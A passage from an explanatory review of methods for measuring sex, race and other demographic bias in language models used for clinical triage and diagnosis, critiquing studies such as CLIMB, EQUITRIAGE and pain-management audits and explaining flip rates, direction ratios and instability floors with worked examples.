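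Other models change much less. LLaMA 2 7B goes from 0.72 to 0.85, and Asclepius falls slightly, from 0.70 to 0.65. These models probably favor the same names for nearly every diagnosis, so little cancels out. AssocMAD includes this preference, which the embedding test would subtract, even though it has little to do with medicine.

### Whether the model favors the right sex

Zhang and colleagues calculated AssocMAD only for diagnoses that either sex can have. For sex-specific diagnoses, they used correctness of sex preference, which is the share of female-only diagnoses for which women's names are more likely on average than men's, and the equivalent share for male-only diagnoses.

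LLaMA 2 7B scores 0.00 on female-only diagnoses and 0.99 on male-only ones, so it favors men's names for nearly all diagnoses, including diseases of the cervix. The 13B version scores 0.94 and 0.14, so it favors women's names for nearly all diagnoses, including most of those that only men can have.

AssocMAD can't show this because it ignores whether a group is above or below the mean. A diagnosis with figures of 0.3% for men and 0.1% for women scores 0.5, and so does one with the figures reversed. On the sex-only version of AssocMAD, which compares all the women's names with all the men's, the 7B and 13B models score 0.39 and 0.53, both positive even though the models lean in opposite directions.

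The two correctness scores add up to 2 for a perfect model and to about 1 for a model that ignores the diagnosis, whichever sex it favors. The totals for CLIMB's 13 models range from 0.77 to 1.16, so none of them did much better than chance at matching sex-specific diseases to the right names.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the differences between the sexes are usually small, and that the models fail to recognize these diagnoses as sex-specific. That may be true of LLaMA 3 8B, whose sex score of 0.17 means the favored sex's names are about 1.4 times as likely as the other sex's. The explanation is less convincing for LLaMA 2 13B, whose score of 0.53 means they are more than three times as likely, at least for the sex-neutral diagnoses.

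A simpler explanation is that the prompt mostly measures which names a model tends to produce after the words "the name:". Researchers could test this by recording the names' probabilities with a neutral word in place of the diagnosis, then measuring how much each diagnosis changes them.

### How much depends on the names

CLIMB uses names because a model might detect a bias test from a label such as "Black patient". But a name also suggests age, religion and social class. The names in CLIMB are popular among babies in one city, while most hospital patients are adults. Popular names also aren't necessarily distinctive, and a name that is common in two groups is weak evidence that a patient belongs to either.

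Zhang and colleagues scored almost every diagnosis in the catalogue, so they saw no need for significance tests on the choice of diagnoses. But their sample of names was small. To see how much the choice of names mattered, they recalculated the scores with only the most popular name in each group, then with the top two, three and four.

| Names per group | Mistral v0.1 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 70B |
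|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

Mistral's score falls with every name added. If the groups didn't differ and the score came only from quirks of individual names, it should shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of names, from 0.57 to about 0.25. It falls to 0.29. This comparison is only rough because the names aren't a random sample, but it suggests that a large part of Mistral's score reflects particular names and that the score would keep falling if more were added.

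LLaMA 2 7B's score rises from 0.55 to 0.87 when the third name is added, presumably because the model gives one of the new names a very high probability. A group's association score is a plain average, so one likely name can outweigh the other four. Zhang and colleagues say their key observations hold for any number of names, but with three names the 7B model replaces the 13B model as the most biased of the 13 models.

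*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) controls for word rarity when testing whether models link elite Chilean surnames to high social status. Elite surnames tend to be unusual, so the study compared them with ten common surnames and ten rare ones that carry no status. All eight models linked the elite names to high status more strongly than the rare names without status, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. CLIMB has no comparable control.

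### Wording, language and the missing right answer

CLIMB uses one English prompt. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) tests associations between 89 diseases and demographic groups with ten wordings in each of four languages. Its sentences name the groups directly, as in "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", and it compares the probability a model assigns to each version.

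The results varied greatly by language. The Mistral and LLaMA models favored women in Chinese and men in French. They favored Black patients in English and Spanish, and white patients in Chinese and French. An English-only score therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

Chen and colleagues also had a correct answer for ethnicity to compare the models against, which CLIMB lacks. For 15 of the diseases, they found official US figures on how common the disease is in each ethnic group. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of groups the same way, −1 when they order every pair oppositely, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Across the publicly available models they tested, the median was −0.05 and the highest value was 0.33, so the associations did not reflect real disease rates.

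If a disease really is more common in one ethnic group, a model that has learned this will score worse on AssocMAD than a model with no information about the disease. The results from Cross-Care suggest that accurate knowledge of such differences explains little of what these models do, but usable figures exist for only 15 diseases, so nobody can check this across the whole catalogue.

The same study shows how hard it is to trace associations back to training text. Chen and colleagues counted how often disease and group words appeared near each other in the Pile, a large public training collection. "White" had the highest count for 87 of the 89 diseases, but that count includes phrases such as "white blood cells". They tried to filter these out with software but gave up because it was too slow for so much text.

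### The 2026 audit of ClinicalBERT

ClinicalBERT, released in 2019, is a small model trained on notes from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. It predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) inserted eight demographic descriptions, such as "white male" and "Asian female", into 98 sentences from the MIMIC-III notes. For example, in "The black male patient requested not to unwrap", the test hides "requested" and records the probability the model gives that word.

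This is the reverse of CLIMB's approach, because the patient's identity is given and the model predicts the description. For words about behavior and cooperation, the score is

log P(word | group) − log P(word | white male).

The same word appears in both terms, so its general frequency cancels out. This avoids the main weakness of AssocMAD. For words about who makes decisions, such as "requested" and "declined", Soetan compared the probabilities without taking logarithms.

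The clearest result is that ClinicalBERT gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for Black men and Black women than for white men. It also gave "agitated" a lower probability for Black patients and a higher one for Hispanic and Asian men.

Soetan then asked whether the model had learned these differences from the notes. "Refused" appears 15.4 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in white patients' notes, yet the model was less likely to use the word for Black women. Of the 32 findings, 21 were the opposite of the pattern in the notes. Soetan concludes that the model mostly creates its bias itself instead of learning it from the data, and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

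The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Soetan describes all 32 findings as statistically significant, but the tables list only 17 significant tests. The comparison with the notes includes words with no significant test listed, such as "cooperative". Soetan also reports that all 17 tests remain significant after a standard correction for running many tests. But two of them have p-values of 0.050, which would remain significant only if every test had been significant before the correction, and the appendix reports some that weren't. The four results for "requested" and "agreed" in Black patients are much more reliable, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

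The small word counts are a bigger problem. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76 per 10,000 words, which suggests that the sample contained only about 2,100 words. The rates for Hispanic patients suggest a sample of about 2,400 words. Some of the differences are also negligible. "Agreed" appears 5.4 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 5.2 times for white patients, and Soetan counts the model's lower probability for Black patients as contradicting the notes. Soetan calls these reversals "amplification", which normally means exaggerating a difference that is already in the data.

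### From associations to decisions

An association could be harmful in itself, for instance if a model writes teaching cases in which every heart patient is a man. For clinical decisions, associations matter mainly if models with stronger ones also treat patients more unequally.

Research on older models gives little reason to assume that these scores predict bias in practice. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) compared results from the embedding test with bias in practical tasks and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. They advised researchers not to rely on such tests to measure bias.

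Part of the problem was that the two kinds of score often measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using words taken from the tasks. Correlations were then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still close to zero for detecting hate speech. The choice of test sentences also matters. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an association measure correlated strongly with task bias on one dataset but did not correlate with it on another.

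Newer models show a similar gap. X gave eight of them only a surname and asked them to divide 100 points among universities of different prestige, and among types of school. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones. X then had the models score 192 invented profiles for academic places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, varying only the name. This changed Gemini's average score by a hundredth of a point. For five of the eight models, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

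Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.8, so this doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. The profiles also listed clear evidence about each applicant, and an association may influence the answer more when a patient's case is ambiguous.

In the closest clinical comparison, Tsintsiper and colleagues removed the patient's sex from their 50 cases and asked four chatbots to guess it. At the middle temperature, GPT-4o-mini guessed female 70% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four always guessed male for cardiology and female for psychiatry, though each of these results comes from very few cases.

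When the four chatbots could decline to guess, GPT-4o-mini always declined. But it listed different diagnoses for the male and female versions more often than the other three did, though its answers also varied most as the temperature rose. Even so, a model that never states an association can give men and women different diagnoses. In CLIMB, too, the models with the highest AssocMAD are often not the ones whose diagnoses change most when the patient's details change.

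## Scores based on changes in the model's clinical decisions

Researchers can score a model's answers to the two versions of a matched case by counting how often the answer changes, checking which version is treated worse, or testing whether the changes produce an overall gap between women and men. These scores can seem to contradict each other. One model in EQUITRIAGE rated the woman less urgent in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man less urgent in 10, yet it met the audit's limits for group fairness.

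### The scores on ten invented patients

Suppose a model assesses ten patients twice, with each patient described once as a woman and once as a man. Each time, it assigns an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level and lists likely diagnoses. Every patient has four diagnoses on record.

| Patient | Nurse's level | Admitted to hospital | Model's level: woman | Model's level: man | Diagnoses found: woman | Diagnoses found: man |
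|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | yes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | no | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | no | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | no | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | no | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | no | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | no | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | no | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

CLIMB's extrinsic score uses the diagnoses:

change in recall = recall for the altered patient − recall for the original patient.

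If the original patients are men, the model finds 24 of 40 diagnoses (60%) for the men and 22 of 40 (55%) for the women, so the score is −5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found small but consistent changes of this kind in all their models. Gains and losses cancel in this score, as they do here for patients 2 and 3. The score is also zero if the model finds two diagnoses in each version of a case but not the same two.

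The flip rate uses the triage levels:

flip rate = pairs in which the two levels differ ÷ all pairs.

The levels differ for patients 4, 5, 8 and 9, so the flip rate is 40%. To see whether the changes favor one sex, Young and Matthews calculate

direction ratio = pairs in which the woman is rated less urgent ÷ pairs in which the man is.

Here that is 3 ÷ 1, or 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the changes hurt women and men equally often.

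Neither score reflects how far a patient moves. For that, a researcher can average the differences in level, with or without their signs:

mean shift = average of (woman's level − man's level)

mean absolute shift = average of the same differences, ignoring the sign.

The four differences are +2, −1, +1 and +1, so the mean shift is +0.3 and the mean absolute shift is 0.5. Higher ESI numbers are less urgent, so a positive mean shift means the model rated women as less urgent on average. Both averages treat all steps on the scale as equal, which is questionable because moving a patient from level 1 to level 2 could delay a lifesaving intervention, while moving one from level 4 to level 5 means the patient is expected to need one fewer test.

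The remaining scores compare women and men as groups. They correspond to the group fairness definitions introduced earlier, with levels 1 and 2 counted as urgent.

demographic parity difference = |share of women marked urgent − share of men marked urgent|

equalized odds gap = the larger of the difference in hit rates and the difference in false-alarm rates

calibration gap = the largest difference, at any one level, between the admission rates of the women and the men whom the model put there

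The model marks four of the ten women and four of the ten men as urgent, so the parity difference is 0. In both versions, it marks all three patients whom the nurse considered urgent and wrongly marks one of the other seven, so the equalized odds gap is 0. The hospital admitted three of the four women and three of the four men at level 2, and nobody at the other levels, so the calibration gap is 0 too.

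This model changed four of ten decisions, three of them against the woman, and still got a perfect result on every group score. Patients 4 and 5 cancel out because one is rated urgent only as a man and the other only as a woman. Patients 8 and 9 drop from level 3 to the less urgent level 4 as women, but only moves across the line between levels 2 and 3 affect the parity difference.

### Five models on the Boston triage cases

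Young and Matthews gave 18,714 vignettes to five models under four prompts. Five answers were unreadable, which left 374,275 evaluations. These are the results for the standard prompt:

| Model | Agreement with nurses | Flip rate | Direction ratio (95% interval) | Parity difference | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.54 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 0.021 | 0.013 |
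| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.46 | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.50 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.44 | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | 0.007 | 0.020 |

The agreement figure is weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. All five models underused level 1. Gemini assigned it in 1.6% of its answers, while nurses had assigned it to 16.8% of the patients.

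Before running the models, Young and Matthews set limits for most of these scores. They attributed a flip rate below 5% to random variation and treated one above 15% as systematic bias. They accepted a parity difference below 0.05 and a calibration gap below 0.03. All five models meet the parity and calibration limits. All five have flip rates above 5%, but only Nemotron's is above 15%. Young and Matthews set no limit for the direction ratio. They set one for the equalized odds gap but give no results for that score.

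DeepSeek and Gemini have flip rates too close to tell apart statistically, but their direction ratios differ clearly. Mistral and Nemotron have the same direction ratio, but their flip rates differ by 31 points.

Combining the two scores shows how often each model favored the man or the woman. In every 100 pairs, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2 and the man in about 3.8, a net disadvantage to women of 4.4. For Gemini the figures are 6.7 and 5.0, a net disadvantage to women of 1.7. Nemotron rated the woman as less urgent in 21.0 pairs and the man in 22.8, a net disadvantage to men of 1.8. Nemotron's answer for a given patient is therefore the most likely to change with the patient's gender and name, while DeepSeek shows the largest net disadvantage to women as a group.

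The net figures are also easier to compare with earlier work than the ratios are. Young and Matthews describe their ratios as much larger than the 2.1% that Guerra-Adames and colleagues found in a test on more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, but a ratio of 2.15 can't be compared directly with a difference of 2.1%. If the Bordeaux figure is a net difference, it lies between Gemini's 1.7 and DeepSeek's 4.4.

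### How DeepSeek passes the group tests

DeepSeek's bias is strongest for chest pain, where it changed 91 decisions against women and 10 against men, a ratio of 9.1. The ratio is 3.9 for neurological complaints, 2.4 for abdominal pain and 1.5 for psychiatric complaints. Over the whole test, DeepSeek changed about 410 more decisions against women than against men, and chest pain accounts for 81 of these, about a fifth. In an average over all 9,346 pairs, those 81 amount to less than 1%.

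The parity difference makes the bias look even smaller because it counts only changes that cross the line between levels 2 and 3. The published value of 0.024 corresponds to a net 2.4 patients in 100. Even if all of DeepSeek's changes had crossed that line, the difference would have been 0.044, still within the preset limit.

The calibration gap is small because the test uses matched cases. Young and Matthews linked each vignette to whether the real patient was admitted, transferred or died, so the female and male versions of a patient have the same outcome. DeepSeek also gave both versions the same level in 88% of pairs. The women and men at each level are therefore mostly versions of the same patients, and their admission rates can hardly differ. (This assumes that the calculation included both versions, which the nearly identical rates suggest.) Even Nemotron, which changed almost half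 its decisions, has a gap of only 0.020. Young and Matthews rightly conclude that a hospital checking only calibration would miss DeepSeek's bias. But because matching almost guarantees a small gap, the result is weak evidence that the model would be well calibrated for the real women and men who come to a hospital.

Young and Matthews had planned to judge remedies for bias by how much each one reduced the parity difference, but their first two models were within the limit from the start. So they switched to the flip rate and the direction ratio before testing the other three models, and they disclose the change.

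An overall direction ratio can also hide opposite biases in different age groups. GPT-4.1-Nano's overall ratio of 1.11 is nearly neutral, but its ratio is 0.80 for patients under 45 and 1.68 for those 65 and over, so the model tends to disadvantage younger men and older women. Gemini's ratio rises from 0.91 to 2.13 across the same age groups, and DeepSeek's peaks at 2.90 between 45 and 64. Research on human care suggests a different pattern. Young and Matthews cite a study by Vaccarino and colleagues in which women under 50 who were hospitalized for a heart attack died at more than twice the rate of men their age, a gap that disappeared in old age. An audit designed to detect only the known human pattern could miss these models' biases.

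DeepSeek's ratio also varies by race, from 1.92 for Black patients to 2.79 for Hispanic patients. Hispanic patients made up 7.8% of the hospital's visits. If their share of the sample is similar, the 2.79 is based on only about 100 changed decisions, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

These figures don't measure harm directly, because when the two versions of a patient get different triage levels, the woman's may be the correct one. The chest-pain result is worrying because the changes consistently go in the same direction, and because undertriage of women with heart problems is already well documented.

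### How the prompt changes the scores

Young and Matthews tried three alternatives to the standard prompt. In the first, they told the model to reason step by step through the complaint, the vital signs and the resources needed. In the second, they told it to use only clinical severity and not let age, gender, race or name influence its judgment. In the third, they removed the patient's name, age and gender from the case. The results for the third prompt depend heavily on how much the models' answers vary at random.

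| Model | Agreement: standard | Agreement: step by step | Agreement: fairness instruction | Flip rate: standard | Flip rate: step by step | Flip rate: fairness instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 12.0% | 57.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 11.7% | 11.6% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 9.9% | 46.9% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 12.7% | 46.9% | 34.3% |
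| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.37 | 43.8% | 63.9% | 48.9% |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement with the nurses in all five models and raised the flip rate by 20 to 46 points in four of them. Gemini's flip rate stayed the same only because the model put 93% of patients at level 1, which left few decisions to change.

Young and Matthews think that listing risk factors one by one leads a model to treat each as a reason for more urgency. That could well explain the milder declines, but Gemini's collapse is so complete that a technical fault is also possible. The prompt specifies numbered steps and a final level, and the answers had a length limit, so the software that extracts the level could have picked up a "1" from the list. Checking a sample of the raw answers would show whether this happened.

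A lower direction ratio isn't necessarily an improvement. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35. But the model changed so many more decisions that the net disadvantage to women roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 in every 100 pairs, and the parity difference rose to 0.075, above the limit.

The fairness instruction worked best on Gemini. Its direction ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 and its parity difference from 0.021 to 0.006, with no loss of agreement. However, Gemini changed just as many decisions as before. DeepSeek's direction ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. The flip rate roughly tripled or quadrupled for Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano.

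Young and Matthews suggest that an instruction to disregard demographics may draw a model's attention to them. This is plausible for GPT-4.1-Nano, whose ratio moved from 1.11 to 0.80, meaning that the extra changes went mostly against men. Mistral's ratio was 1.05, so its extra changes went almost equally in both directions. The longer prompt may instead have made Mistral's answers less stable, which could be tested by running identical cases twice under that prompt.

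### Changing sex and race together

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a triage study from the University of Pennsylvania, swaps both sex and race in the same case, which CLIMB and EQUITRIAGE never do. Lee and colleagues used a small, publicly downloadable sample of the Boston emergency records, so they could send cases to commercial models. Each patient appears in 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Removing patients with little data left 190 patients, or 2,280 cases. Seven models assigned ESI levels at temperature 0, and Lee and colleagues compared the average level of each group, so the difference between two groups is a mean shift.

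With GPT-4o-mini, the average level was 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for white men, a gap of two-thirds of a level. Men and women overall differed by only 0.11, so comparing only by sex would have missed most of this gap. GPT-4o-mini and two Claude 3 models rated women as significantly more urgent than men, the opposite of what DeepSeek and Gemini did in EQUITRIAGE. Lee and colleagues describe white men as the least favored group across all models, but in their results this is true of only three of the seven, including one tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences.

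The large gaps need checking because the averages for four models appear to come from fewer than 190 patients. Every average for GPT-4o-mini is a whole number divided by 65, which suggests 65 patients. The averages for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet similarly fit 44, 60 and 42 patients.

| Model | Patients that fit the averages | Gap between most and least favored group |
|---|---|---|
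| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | 0.66 levels |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini | 190 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 190 | 0.06 |

All the large gaps come from models scored on few patients, so how those patients were chosen matters a great deal. For instance, if the other 125 patients had received the same level in every version, GPT-4o-mini's gap over all 190 would be 0.23. Llama's result is more secure. Its racial differences are statistically significant, but the largest gap is about one-seventeenth of a level.

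Lee and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning reduced bias, which seems to contradict EQUITRIAGE. GPT-4o-mini's gap, for example, fell from 0.66 to 0.23. However, the averages for the step-by-step prompt are consistent with a sample of 129 patients, so the two prompts were probably not compared on the same people. The studies also measured different things, and the gap between groups can shrink while more individual decisions change. Under EQUITRIAGE's fairness instruction, Nemotron's parity difference fell from 0.007 to 0.000 while its flip rate rose from 43.8% to 48.9%.

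The two studies' results are more consistent on accuracy. GPT-4o's agreement with the Boston nurses fell from 0.56 to 0.39 with a step-by-step prompt, but its agreement with the expert answers to teaching cases in the official ESI handbook hardly changed (0.92 and 0.91). Some of the decline in EQUITRIAGE may therefore reflect disagreement with nurses' quick judgments as well as worse triage.

### Comparing each group with an unlabeled patient

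Omar and colleagues used the unlabeled version of each case as the control. They converted each answer to a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for "non-urgent" and 1 for "urgent" on the triage question, and calculated

bias score = |group's average − control's average|.

In the first version of the study, the triage differences were small. Across all nine models, Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to be rated urgent than the control. The largest differences were in how often the models recommended a mental health assessment. GPT-4o recommended one 73% more often for unhoused patients than for the control.

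The published version is larger, with more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' own institution, reports that models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

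Later tests also found that recommendations for mental health screening varied with the patient's demographic label. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 cases. The model recommended screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same four questions to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that bases its answers on medical literature, using 100 cases and 20 labels. Its answers on triage, testing and treatment were consistent across labels, but its answers on mental health screening differed sharply.

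One explanation is that the mental health question has the fewest established rules, which leaves more room for stereotypes. Another is that emergency notes rarely mention sexual orientation unless it is relevant, so when the test adds it, a model may treat the mention itself as a hint about what the clinician should look into. Comparing a patient labeled bisexual with one labeled heterosexual would separate the effect of the identity from the effect of mentioning it, which comparing either with an unlabeled patient can't do.

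### Mostly no difference in pain management

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, by the same team as EQUITRIAGE, got a very different result. It used 58,080 responses, most of them collected in November 2026, from 17 models in 24 configurations (some models ran both with and without extended reasoning). The researchers drafted six of the cases with help from Claude and took the other 50 from Q-Pain, an older set by a clinical expert. Each patient was a man or a woman from one of four racial groups, identified by either a label or a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on opioid treatment, and the researchers compared the responses for each identity with those for a white man in the same case.

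Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 were significant at the usual threshold before correction for multiple testing, and none were afterward. When the researchers corrected within each configuration separately, six differences remained significant, all favoring Black patients. In the largest of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than white men.

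A test can also find no difference because it is too small. The researchers therefore tested for equivalence, counting a difference as practically zero only if its whole 90% interval was inside a chosen margin. The evidence for equivalence is strong for pain ratings, where 237 of 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases met this standard with a margin of a quarter of a point. It is less certain for how often models offered an opioid, where 229 of 238 differences met the standard with a margin of 10 percentage points but only 170 did with a margin of five. On the six drafted cases, the test could not rule out differences of about 20 points for the first four models.

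In EQUITRIAGE, DeepSeek's net disadvantage to women was 4.4 decisions in 100. A bias of that size in opioid decisions would fall within the 10-point margin. Many of the pain cases were also easy to decide. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, and a model that answers this consistently is unlikely to change its decision for a different patient.

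The pain study also shows how details of a test can remove or create a bias. In a pilot, the cases stated the patient's own pain rating, and the four models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. This left them almost no opportunity to show bias, so the researchers deleted the rating. Later, when names were the only cue, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of white men. Nearly all of this difference came from one of the two white male names. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker's and 0.01 above Todd Walsh's.

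Differences between models were far larger than differences between patients. On the Q-Pain cases, the clinical expert chose the low opioid dose every time. When the patient was a white man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93%.

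## Telling bias from random variation in the model's answers

Some of the changed decisions counted in a flip rate would have occurred even if the two texts had been identical, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Young and Matthews allowed for this with their preset limit of 5%. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring this random variation instead, by running the same input again and recording how often the model's decision changes. This rate, called the instability floor, is far above 5% for some models.

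### Why the same text can get different answers

Above temperature 0, sampling alone makes a model's answers vary. If a model picks one triage level 60% of the time and another 40% of the time for the same text, two runs on that text will disagree 48% of the time.

Even at temperature 0, a model sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 at each step and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

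A language model computes its probabilities with a very large number of such additions. Their order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. If that happens early in a written explanation, everything after it can change too.

Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which hardware and request grouping alone changed a model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has demonstrated software that keeps the order of additions fixed, though it runs more slowly. But researchers who use a commercial service usually can't control these factors, and the provider may also update the model without changing its name.

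### How the floor enters the flip rate

Suppose a model marks a patient as urgent with probability p when the record describes a man and with probability q when it describes a woman. Two runs on the man's version disagree if the first answer is yes and the second no, or the reverse, so

floor for the man's version = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The floor for the woman's version is 2q(1 − q). An audit usually runs each version once, and the two answers differ with probability

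expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

The average of the two floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), or p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this from the expected flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)². Therefore, as long as the runs are independent,

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p − q)².

The difference p − q is the demographic effect an audit is meant to detect, but it raises the flip rate only by its square. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the floors (the flip rates from random variation alone) are 0.48 and 0.50, which average 0.49. The squared difference is 0.01, so a ten-point disadvantage to women raises the expected flip rate by one point, from 0.49 to 0.50.

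Here are three invented models:

| Model | Chance that the man is marked urgent | Chance that the woman is | Average floor | Effect squared | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic, biased | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Erratic, unbiased | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Steady, more biased | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The first two models have the same flip rate, although only one is biased. The third has the lowest flip rate but the largest bias against women, so a researcher who ranked the models by flip rate would recommend it.

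Measuring the floor on the original version alone isn't enough either. If the chances are 0.6 for the man and 0.7 for the woman, the expected flip rate is 0.46, which is lower than the man's floor of 0.48. Because the effect makes the woman's answers steadier, subtracting only the man's floor would give a negative number.

For the five triage levels, the same algebra shows that the amount added to the average floor is half the sum of the squared differences in probability at each level. If ten percentage points of probability move from level 2 to level 3, the amount added is (0.01 + 0.01) ÷ 2, which is again 0.01.

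### How large the floors are

Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote 16 cases and had each model handle every case in stages, from triage and ordering tests to prescribing and documentation. They recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case. They ran their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten times on each case with nothing changed. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so the 96 decisions gave 4,320 comparisons. The two runs disagreed in 374 of these, so the rate of disagreement from random variation alone was 8.7%.

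The floor varied widely around this average. It was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for flagging caution about a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for flagging caution, so the model may have interpreted that question differently from one run to the next. Most of the variation came from a few borderline decisions. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model gave the same answer all ten times. A floor therefore depends on how many borderline decisions the test set contains. An earlier attempt with only four cases gave a floor of 13.6%.

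The results for all six models follow. The "urgent" column covers whether the patient belongs at ESI level 1 or 2, which is the decision closest to a triage audit.

| Model | Parameters | Where it ran | Floor, all decisions | Floor, urgent or not | Floor, all decisions, at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B | laptop | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | undisclosed | cloud | 6.7% | 6.7% | not tested |
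| Claude Haiku 4.5 | undisclosed | cloud | 8.7% | 7.6% | not tested |
| Mistral | 7B | laptop | 9.5% | 26.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | laptop | 21.5% | 43.9% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8B | laptop | 23.7% | 31.0% | 2.7% |

The floors show no pattern by model size, developer or hosting. The two smallest models of known size have the lowest and the highest floor. Six models are too few to rule out a general pattern, especially since each ran at its own default settings, but a researcher clearly can't guess a model's floor from its description. Llama's 43.9% is not far from the 50% expected from coin tosses.

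Temperature 0 removed the variation in three of the four models run on a laptop and most of it in the fourth. It was less effective for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on Groq's cloud service, where variation fell from 10.0% at temperature 1 to 2.4% at temperature 0. The service reported 48 different system configurations over 400 calls, so the system probably changed during the test.

A test at temperature 0 hides some shifts in the probability of the model's answers and exaggerates others, so it can't replace an audit at the temperature a hospital will use.

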